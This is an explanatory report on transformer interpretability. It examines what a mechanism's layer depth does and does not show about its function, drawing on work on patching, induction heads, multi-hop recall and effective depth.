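# What the Layer Location of a Mechanism Does and Does Not Reveal About Its Function

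## Layers, components and the meaning of location

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed sequence of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, often infer what a part of the network does from how early or late it comes in that sequence. A typical inference is that an attention head in the last quarter of the network selects the output. Neurologists have long drawn similar conclusions from the location of a brain injury.

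Published papers tend to infer a mechanism's function from its layer location only in passing. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of what happens when random vectors follow a language model's prompt, maps how much attention those vectors receive at each depth, but leaves out the last two layers. It argues that attention there "reflects output formation rather than reasoning computation", because the model's internal vectors at that depth are already almost linearly related to its word scores and late feed-forward modules shape the distribution over words. The paper notes that its main result does not depend on the exclusion, so the argument matters little in this case. But inferring that attention in late layers reflects output formation is a substantive step, and whether it holds depends on what a layer is and what it means for something to happen in one.

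### What a layer adds

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

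A layer is one block with two parts, an attention part and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward module). Let h₀ stand for the embeddings and hₙ for the stream after layer n. The update, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is

h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

Only the attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the stream. When a head gives a token a large weight, researchers say it attends to that token. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function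 to each of them, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. A component is any of these parts that a researcher studies separately, whether a head, an MLP or a single neuron.

Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives, for a model with twelve layers such as GPT-2 small,

h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where aₙ and mₙ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP of layer n. So the final vector is the embedding plus twenty-four additions. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, in which whatever a layer adds persists until some later layer cancels it.

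To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, a layer's index divided by the number of layers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for instance, compares two Qwen models with a Llama model this way. Layer 24 has a relative depth of 0.75 in a 32-layer model and 0.3 in an 80-layer one. Many papers number layers from zero, so "layer 9" of GPT-2 small is the tenth of twelve, and its relative depth is 0.75 if layers are counted from zero or 0.83 if they are counted from one. In a shallow network, this choice can determine whether a head falls in "the last quarter". Using relative depth also assumes that equal fractions of two networks are comparable stages, which is an empirical question.

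### From the stream to a prediction

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit for token i.

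Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the logit of "Paris" is a sum of contributions from the embedding, a₁, m₁ and so on. A given head output along the "Paris" row raises that logit by the same amount whether the head is in layer 2 or layer 12. Probabilities do not add like this. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a component that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises the token's probability from 27% to 73% if that logit was 1 below the other token's, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if it was 5 above. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends logit differences over probabilities partly for this reason.

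The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part and again before the unembedding. As Barez and colleagues explain, this is close to a plain rescaling for any fixed input, and researchers can fold it into the neighbouring weights, so the shares remain comparable.

A second qualification, more important for the rest of this report, is that the terms in the sum are not independent. The attention output a₉ is a function of h₈, which includes every earlier term. The sum therefore describes only one finished run. Finding what the logit of "Paris" would have been without a₃ requires an intervention, because removing a₃ also changes the input, and possibly the output, of every later component.

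### Ablation, patching and KL divergence

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on some other text, and the choice can affect the result. If the model's behaviour changes, that behaviour depended on the component, at least for the inputs tested.

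Activation patching replaces an internal vector, or activation, with the corresponding one from a run on a different text. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the MLP outputs. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one MLP output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the method detects components that deal with the landmark but not those that handle, say, English grammar.

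KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With P for the intact model's distribution over next tokens and Q for the altered model's,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the intact model gives them 90% and 10% while the altered one gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.23 in natural logarithms; with P and Q exchanged it is 0.31, so the order matters. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, it registers any change in the output, including changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

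### Four questions in "where is it?"

Suppose a 24-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and we know that only four components matter and exactly what each one does. The example is invented, but its outline follows the account of such prompts in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024). In layer 10, a head attends to "capital" and adds a marker to the last position indicating that the next word should be a capital city. In layer 14, another head copies "France" to the last position. The MLP in layer 17 combines the marker with the country and adds a vector for "Paris". At this point the copied "France" has a higher logit than "Paris", and a head in layer 22 reads it from the last position and subtracts it.

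Where, in this model, is the capital of France?

The question can mean where an experimenter can read the information. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from activations. At the position of "France", a probe can recover "Paris" from h₀ onwards, before any layer has run, because the embedding identifies the country and the probe can learn from its own training data which capital goes with which country. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to an intermediate activation, would find "Paris" only at the last position and only from layer 17. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Both results concern availability, because the stream carries a feature forward even when nothing later uses it (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026, *Encoded Early, Used Late*).

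"Where is it?" can also mean where a change alters the output, and to find that the experimenter has to ablate or patch. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) call information decodable if someone can recover it from the network's internal activations, and call those activations causal to the extent that the output depends on them. In the invented model, suppose the experimenter overwrites the stream at "France" with the stream from a prompt about Italy. The answer becomes "Rome" if the patch comes before layer 14. After layer 14 the patch has no effect, although a probe at that position would still recover a capital up to layer 24. Ablating the head in layer 10 destroys the answer, even though neither "France" nor "Paris" passes through that head. An experiment can also test whether a readable direction affects the output by finding it with a probe and then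 deleting it, as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does in small models that process brackets.

The direction of a patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that put corrupted material into an intact run, which test whether a component is necessary, from patches that put intact material into a corrupted run, which test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "The currency of Japan is". Patching the layer 14 head's output from this prompt into the French run removes "Paris". Patching its output from the French run into the Japanese run does not restore "Paris", because the marker for a capital is still missing. The head is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and an experimenter who ran only the second kind of patch would have missed it.

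Location can also mean the place where the model carries out the operation, here the step from the country to its capital, which happens in the MLP of layer 17. A successful patch at layer 17 would not establish this, because an intact activation already reflects the work of all earlier layers. Inserting the output of layer 17 into a corrupted run could restore "Paris" even if layer 12 had made the conversion and layer 17 had only amplified it. The experimenter needs evidence that the MLP receives the country as input and outputs the capital. Path patching helps because it lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen later component.

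In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report the digit at place D of a number N in base B, which equals ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. To test whether N, B and D had already been combined at D's position before the answer positions drew on it, they replaced the information passing between these positions with information from prompts that differed only in N, only in B or only in D. All three replacements should change the answer if this route carries an intermediate result such as N/Bᴰ, but only the D replacement should change it if the route carries just the value of D.

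Searching for an operation's location assumes that the operation happens in one place. Several layers might each perform part of it, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that heads and layers are the natural units of a network.

A component's role is the operation it performs, which is distinct from its location, though people often give a location when asked about a role. Sharkey and colleagues treat breaking a network into components, describing what each one does and testing the description as separate steps. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) supplies terms for the descriptions. A mover head raises the logit of the token it attends to, and a negative mover head lowers it. A head of each kind could be in the same layer, at the same relative depth, with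 opposite effects.

The head in layer 22 of the invented model resembles a negative mover head. It suppresses the name of the country and does not act on "Paris". However, its relative depth is 0.92 and ablating it changes the answer from "Paris" to "France", so anyone who had only those two facts would probably conclude that it selects the output. Telling the two descriptions apart requires inputs on which they predict different behavior. With "The currency of France is", a head that selected capitals would have no effect, while this one would still suppress "France".

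*From Noise to Diversity* infers the role of the attention heads in late layers from what is readable there (the near-linear relation between internal vectors and word scores) and from the role of the feed-forward modules in the same layers. Neither premise is about the heads. A head in the second-to-last layer could still bring in a fact from the beginning of the prompt, and the stream around it would be just as readable. The conclusion may still be right, but to establish it someone would have to change the inputs to those heads and see which changes affect their outputs.

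## What the order of layers guarantees

A component's layer shows, without any experiment, which components it can read from and which it can affect, because the architecture fixes the order of layers whatever the model has learned. Attention reads only the current position and earlier ones, so a head in layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 wrote at those positions, but not the output of other heads in layer 10 or of any later layer. Changing the head's output at position 5 can affect only the layer 10 MLP at that position and the later layers from that position onwards. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accordingly describe a transformer's components as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each component to those that read its output and never form a loop.

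This is enough to refute some proposed mechanisms. In the invented model of the previous section, the MLP of layer 17 produces "Paris", so no head in layers 1 to 17 can be copying "Paris" from it. However, the constraint holds only within one run. When a model generates text, it appends each chosen token to its input and runs again, so a result from the last layer can return to layer 1, but only as the embedding of that token.

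The order of layers also limits how many steps a computation can perform in sequence. A head in layer n comes after n − 1 attention sublayers and n − 1 MLPs, so a computation that ends at this head has at most 2(n − 1) earlier steps. At most n − 1 of those can move information between positions. A layer can perform many operations in parallel, but this does not help when one step needs the result of another.

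### Induction heads

The standard example of two steps that must come in order is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises its logit.

This takes two layers because of how a head chooses where to attend. It computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position it can see, and it gives the most weight to positions whose keys have a large dot product with the query. In layer 1, the stream at "Lovelace" holds only the embedding of "Lovelace" (and perhaps its position), so its key cannot reflect that "Ada" came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that in their two-layer models, which had attention but no MLPs, a head in layer 1 attends from each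 token to the previous one and so adds a vector for "Ada" to the stream at "Lovelace". A head in layer 2 then computes its keys from that vector. At the second "Ada", its query matches positions preceded by "Ada", and it copies the token there. The heads did this even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together could not have helped.

A one-layer model can imitate the behaviour in special cases. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that, after the fragment "R", attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the earlier " Ralph" is a single token, so its embedding alone is enough to match it to "R" and predict "alph".

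For the general task, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer must be very large. Their proof uses a communication problem between two people. Alice has k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k and must name Alice's bit at that position. If only Alice may send a message, she needs at least k bits, since she does not know which one Bob wants. The problem can be written as a text in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's tokens. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before every other bit, and another question mark at the end, so continuing the pattern means producing the bit he wants. In a single layer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens, and Alice can summarise her share of that average in a few numbers without seeing Bob's tokens. A one-layer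 model that solved the task would therefore let her send only about h × m × p bits, where h is the number of heads, m the width of the vectors and p the numerical precision in bits. So h × m × p has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, whatever function the model applies after attention. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width suffice, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

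The pair therefore needs two layers unless a single layer is very large. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type trade the number of heads against width and precision, and do not show that any fixed number of heads fails at every width.

In a deeper model, the same reasoning determines very little about location. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head that uses it, but in a twelve-layer model they could be in layers 1 and 2, 5 and 6, or 1 and 12. The layer where a given type of head forms can also vary between training runs that differ only in random seed.

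### Testing for composition in the weights

That one head comes before another means only that it could supply the other with information. Elhage and colleagues test whether the weights of the two heads fit together. Each head has a matrix W_OV, which converts the vector at an attended position into what the head writes, and a matrix W_QK, which turns the vectors at two positions into an attention score. To find whether an earlier head feeds the keys of a later one, which they call K-composition, they compute

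‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the simplest case the earlier head writes along one direction and the later head's keys depend on one direction, and the ratio is then the absolute cosine of the angle between the two. It is 0 if they are at right angles, so that the later head misses everything the earlier one wrote, and 1 if they coincide. Because random matrices also overlap a little, Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Similar ratios measure whether the earlier head feeds the later head's queries (Q-composition) or the content it copies (V-composition).

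"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found strong K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads in its two-layer model. The originally published diagram suggested that this was the only significant composition, but a bug in the code had made it measure something narrower. The corrected diagram keeps the main link and adds others. Two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

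A high ratio shows that the heads are connected, but not what operation they perform together. To identify the operation, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices along the whole path from tokens through the previous-token head to the attention score. The product had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of a matrix that gives high scores to identical tokens. Only this second test bears on the heads' role, and its result would be the same if the heads were three layers apart.

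### A bound on depth, not a measure of it

A component in layer 10 can depend on the nine layers before it, but it doesn't have to. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, and a late head can read it there almost as a head in layer 1 would. In the invented model, the head in layer 10 attends to "capital" and uses only that word's embedding, so it performs the first step of the computation even though nine layers precede it. Every transformer also has a direct path from the embedding to the unembedding that passes through no layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this path tends to hold statistics about pairs of tokens, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

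The input can reach layer 10 by 2⁹ = 512 routes, because each of the nine earlier layers either processes the information or lets it pass in the residual stream. One route skips all nine layers, nine pass through exactly one layer, and 252 pass through four or five. Counting attention and MLP as separate stages gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 routes. Also counting each head separately gives more than five trillion in a model with twelve heads per layer, such as GPT-2 small. We can work out the length of the longest route from the layer number, but not which routes matter.

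In a model without MLPs, a component's input can be divided, up to a point, into contributions from each route. If the experimenter holds the attention weights fixed, the logits are an exact sum over routes, apart from layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues used this to remove all the routes in their two-layer model on which one head copies what another head has written, and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. But holding the attention weights fixed also preserves the previous-token head's influence on where the induction heads attend, so the test shows only that copying through two heads mattered little.

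With MLPs, the input no longer splits into a sum over routes, because applying a nonlinear function to a total is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x − 1) and two routes each deliver 0.8 to it. Either route alone would produce an output of 0, but together they produce 0.6, and there is no correct way to divide that 0.6 between them. The 512 routes are therefore possible connections, not 512 separate parts of the input.

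### When the first fact comes too late

The order of layers can be an obstacle when a model needs one fact to look up another. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only in layer 20, only later layers can look up his spouse, but that fact may be stored in earlier ones.

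They built 82,020 such questions, removed those that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. To find out what an activation encodes, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into a different prompt and has the model generate a description of it. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at "Imagine" in layer 8.9 on average, and the answer at the last position in layer 13.5. When the model could answer for each fact separately but failed the combined question, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

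Biran and colleagues then tested their explanation with back-patching. They recorded the activation at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded activation into an earlier layer at the same position, so the layers in between processed it a second time. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed, depending on the model and the position.

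These figures count a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. No single pair would do as well, and some of the successes may be luck. Back-patching may work because it gives earlier layers access to the bridge entity, but it also gives the model more layers of processing in total, which might help even if the later layers hold every fact they need.

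Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities better in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. During training, the models saw every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. Afterwards, the models reliably answered new two-step questions when the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first did not. Their accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%.

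This seems to happen because a question about a single fact trains only the lower layers to look it up. For such questions, a linear map from layer 5 reproduced the final vector almost exactly, which suggests that the upper layers only convert a finished answer into output. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. With a Llama-style architecture, natural-language data, or both, accuracy was 74% to 83% in the first case and 54% to 66% in the second. The retrained models still had eight layers in sequence, so extra depth cannot explain the gain. The order of layers had been an obstacle only because the upper layers could not look up the facts they needed.

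*Back Attention* (2025) removes the ordering constraint by letting a lower layer attend to the activations of higher layers, stored from an ordinary forward pass. A one-layer transformer with this addition and a two-layer model both learned faster than a plain one-layer model, and the first had 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters. In such an architecture, a component's layer number no longer limits how many steps can come before it.

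In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models usually work through the facts in order. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity became readable at the subject in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step ones and 70% of four-step ones. Their statement that two-step questions show no inversion is true of the average layers but not of individual questions. Since a component cannot use a result that does not yet exist, either the model reached these answers without the bridge entity, perhaps by direct association, or the bridge entity was already present in a form that Patchscopes could not read. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it tends to produce common names such as those of countries. After strict filtering,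 the average gap on four-step questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, and GPT-J, the other model tested, had the expected order on average. The evidence for direct association is therefore only suggestive. If models do answer this way, back-patching may work by making the answer itself easier to recall, as Liu and colleagues propose.

Newer models are better at such questions, though far from reliable. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Gemini 3 Pro, answering without written reasoning, got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

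### When several layers beat one

A task may have many parts without needing many layers. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, derive a condition under which depth helps with in-context learning, where a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt and applies it to a new case. In their main example, the rule is a list of coefficients θ, and each example gives an input x and the output θ · x plus noise. Each layer can extract a limited number of measurements of θ from the examples. Raj and Reddy compare the deep model with a one-layer model that gets as many measurements as all the deep model's layers combined, so the deep model's only advantage is that it can choose later measurements based on earlier ones.

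If θ follows a Gaussian distribution, this advantage disappears. The uncertainty that remains after a measurement depends on what the model measured but not on the value it found, so the best measurements are the same whether the model chooses them in advance or as it goes along. The final error depends only on the set of measurements. Swapping a measurement in layer 2 with one in layer 7 would leave the error unchanged, and a measurement's location would reveal nothing about its purpose.

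The situation changes if θ has the structure of a tree. Suppose each branching point has its own coefficient, and only the coefficients along one path from the root to a leaf are nonzero. In a tree with eight levels, that is eight of 255 coefficients. The sign of the root coefficient determines which branch the path takes, and therefore which coefficient is worth measuring next. A model with eight layers can follow the path one level at a time, but a one-layer model has to choose its measurements beforehand. It can measure a combination of all the coefficients on a level, but this weakens the signal relative to the noise. Raj and Reddy calculate that, at their chosen noise level, this approach can follow the path for about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 when measuring one level at a time.

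Trained models behaved largely as the theory predicts. Deep and shallow models did equally well on Gaussian data. On tree data, the deep model beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute but fell short of their sequential strategy. These models used a simplified, linear form of attention, but the deep model's advantage also appeared with standard attention.

Raj and Reddy tested whether the deep model was choosing measurements step by step. They ran it on one path but, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced its keys, which determine what it measures, with those from a run on another path. The error rose sharply when the two paths diverged near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the paths diverged near the leaves or when the replacement began in a late layer.

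## The usual pattern from early to late layers

The order of layers doesn't determine a component's role, but training tends to divide work among layers in a similar way in many models. If that pattern is strong enough, a component's relative depth is evidence about its role even before anyone experiments on it.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for such a pattern. It covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of its measurements use one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset.

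Researchers deleted each layer in turn, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. These damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than repeating one. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the layers between, swapping did less harm than deleting.

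This tolerance means that most neighbouring layers in the middle cannot depend heavily on each other, at least for predicting ordinary text. If a layer depended on a result from the one just before it, that result would be missing when the two ran in reverse order.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared the residual stream at different depths and found that the layers fell into blocks with similar activations. They proposed four stages based on these blocks and the fragility of the first and last layers.

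Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which early layers supposedly join tokens into whole words and names. As evidence, they found that heads in early layers give much of their attention to the last few tokens, and that this share falls with depth. They also built 16-token inputs, some of which ended in a four-token word. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one head attended most strongly to the first token of such a word when attending from its last token. The head didn't show this pattern when the final tokens did not form a word.

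The declining share of local attention is weaker evidence than the head. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that later heads might attend further back or might just spread their attention over more tokens. Lad and colleagues also count the fragility of the first layer as a sign of detokenization, but they explain it by treating that layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts each token into the form that all later layers require. Converting single tokens is different from joining several, so this fragility does not show that the first layer joins tokens.

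In the second stage, feature engineering, the middle layers supposedly compute the text's meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the depth of the peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the word's meaning was readable well before the next-token prediction had settled. The peak does not show which layers computed that meaning, however, since any layer up to that depth could have contributed.

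The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint and supposedly turns these features into candidates for the next token. The evidence comes from the weights. Each MLP neuron writes along a fixed direction w_out, and multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. Some neurons, which Lad and colleagues call prediction neurons, have an effect close to zero on most tokens and strongly positive on a few. Suppression neurons have a strongly negative effect on a few tokens instead. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit lens distribution also approaches the final distribution fastest where prediction neurons become more common.

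"Ensembling" refers to many such neurons acting together. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which suggests that the two kinds already work side by side in this stage.

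In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening and propose that it removes leftover features and unlikely candidates. MLP outputs are also largest near the end in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice. Predictions became more certain when the block came from the second half of the model, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also raised benchmark scores.

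The neuron counts are more direct evidence of a neuron's role than the probes are, because W_U w_out describes how the neuron affects the output regardless of the prompt. But the counts leave out any effect the neuron has through later layers.

Lad and colleagues call the stages "universal" but caution that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur within one layer, and that the trends are averages that individual tokens may not follow. The number of stages also depends on what one measures. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative scheme with three stages, the first of which mixes information between positions and the last of which refines the prediction. It measures mixing by how evenly a head spreads its attention over earlier tokens. By that measure, mixing often peaks in early layers, but in Llama models it can also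 be high in the middle layers.

### A change at mid-depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. In their main experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset.

They first compared the size of what each layer adds with the size of the stream it adds to:

‖aₙ + mₙ‖ / ‖hₙ₋₁‖

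This relative contribution stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, then drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers.

The direction of the additions changes at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream, which is positive if the layer strengthens what is already there, negative if it erases some of it, and near zero if it writes something new. After a few early layers, the values were negative for most of the first half and positive from the middle onwards. The measure can miss a new feature if the layer also strengthens an old one.

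Csordás and colleagues tested which layers depend on one another by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the output of every later layer changed. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts so that rare dependencies would count. Skipping a layer had a large effect on later layers if it was in the first half of the model and a small effect if it was in the second. Layers in the second half still mattered about as much as earlier ones for the final probabilities, so they evidently contribute to the prediction without building much on each other's results.

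In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effects only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, except for a few layers near the very top. So most of what the second-half layers write at a position helps predict the next token and has little effect on later positions.

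The order of layers guarantees part of this result, since the last layer cannot influence later positions and the second-to-last can do so only through the last. But a layer just past the middle of Llama 3.1 70B already has little influence on later positions, even though there are almost 40 layers above it that could pass on results.

This somewhat supports the argument in *From Noise to Diversity* that attention in late layers reflects output formation. However, that paper leaves out only the last two layers, and in the Llama models the relative contributions grow again in the last few. An average over the second half of the layers is therefore a poor guide to those last few layers.

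The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models show the same contrast between the halves, though less strongly. The 32-billion-parameter model departs from this pattern in its early layers.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a larger model performs the same stages as a smaller one, spread over more layers. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the smaller model best predicted the middle of the larger one. They conclude that the larger model is more likely to be a stretched version of the smaller one than to perform entirely new computations.

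This is the most direct evidence so far for the assumption behind relative depth, that layers the same fraction of the way through two networks are comparable. But it comes from a single pair of models in one family. The maps also predict the whole residual stream rather than what a particular layer adds to it, so two models that move gradually from similar embeddings to similar predictions would probably show some match by relative depth even if their layers performed different operations.

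### Why late contributions look small

A small relative contribution does not by itself indicate a different role, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short calculation. Suppose every layer writes a vector of length 1 in a random direction, independent of the others. In expectation, the squared lengths of such vectors simply add up, so after L layers

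E‖h‖² = L

and the stream has a length of about √L. Layer 10 then adds its vector to a stream of length 3, for a relative contribution of 33%. Layer 50 adds an equally long vector to a stream of length 7, for a contribution of 14%. If the new vector is at right angles to the stream, layer 10 turns the stream by 18 degrees and layer 50 by only 8. The two layers could be performing exactly the same operation.

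A model could compensate by writing longer vectors in later layers, but most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) describe a second obstacle in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Layer normalisation removes the stream's length at each token from a layer's input, so the layer can match the right length only on average.

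Figliolia and Millidge designed an architecture that removes the problem by keeping the length of the stream separate from its direction. Each layer turns the direction by an amount that does not depend on the length. In the resulting models, layers at all depths contributed about equally. These models also outperformed ordinary transformers, by a larger margin the deeper they were. In the ordinary transformers, the stream grew up to 120 times as long. So the weakness of late layers is at least partly a side effect of how transformers add and normalise vectors, and it does not necessarily mean that late layers only need to make small adjustments.

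Some of the evidence for a change at mid-depth avoids this objection. In the calculation above, the relative contribution declines smoothly and falls fastest in the earliest layers, so it does not predict a sharp drop in the middle. It also does not predict the change of sign in the cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. The objection applies more to the skipping experiments, because later layers read a normalised stream, and removing a vector of length 1 from a long stream changes its direction less than removing it from a short one. But this effect cannot easily explain why the same late layer matters for the current token and hardly at all for future ones, because the stream has the same length in both measurements. That difference is therefore the strongest evidence that the two halves do different work.

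### Do harder problems use later layers?

Researchers disagree about whether models rely on later layers when a problem is harder. One might expect them to, since more steps in sequence take more layers.

Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by importance:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions that require several facts in a row. The score did not rise with difficulty in either. They also erased individual tokens from the stream at different depths. In an arithmetic problem, every token of the calculation mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the tokens of later steps did not matter for longer than those of earlier ones.

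Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion with the Qwen 2.5 family. They located the transition between the two phases on HellaSwag (a test of everyday language understanding), GSM8K and the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, which are increasingly difficult. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine similarity changed sign at relative depths of 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73, respectively. Versions of the models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either.

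These measures are too coarse to detect a small shift. Besides the sign change, Hu and colleagues used two measures based on the logit lens. On HellaSwag, the three measures put the transition in Qwen2.5-14B at 0.58, 0.85 and 0.96. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one of the logit lens measures put it at 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

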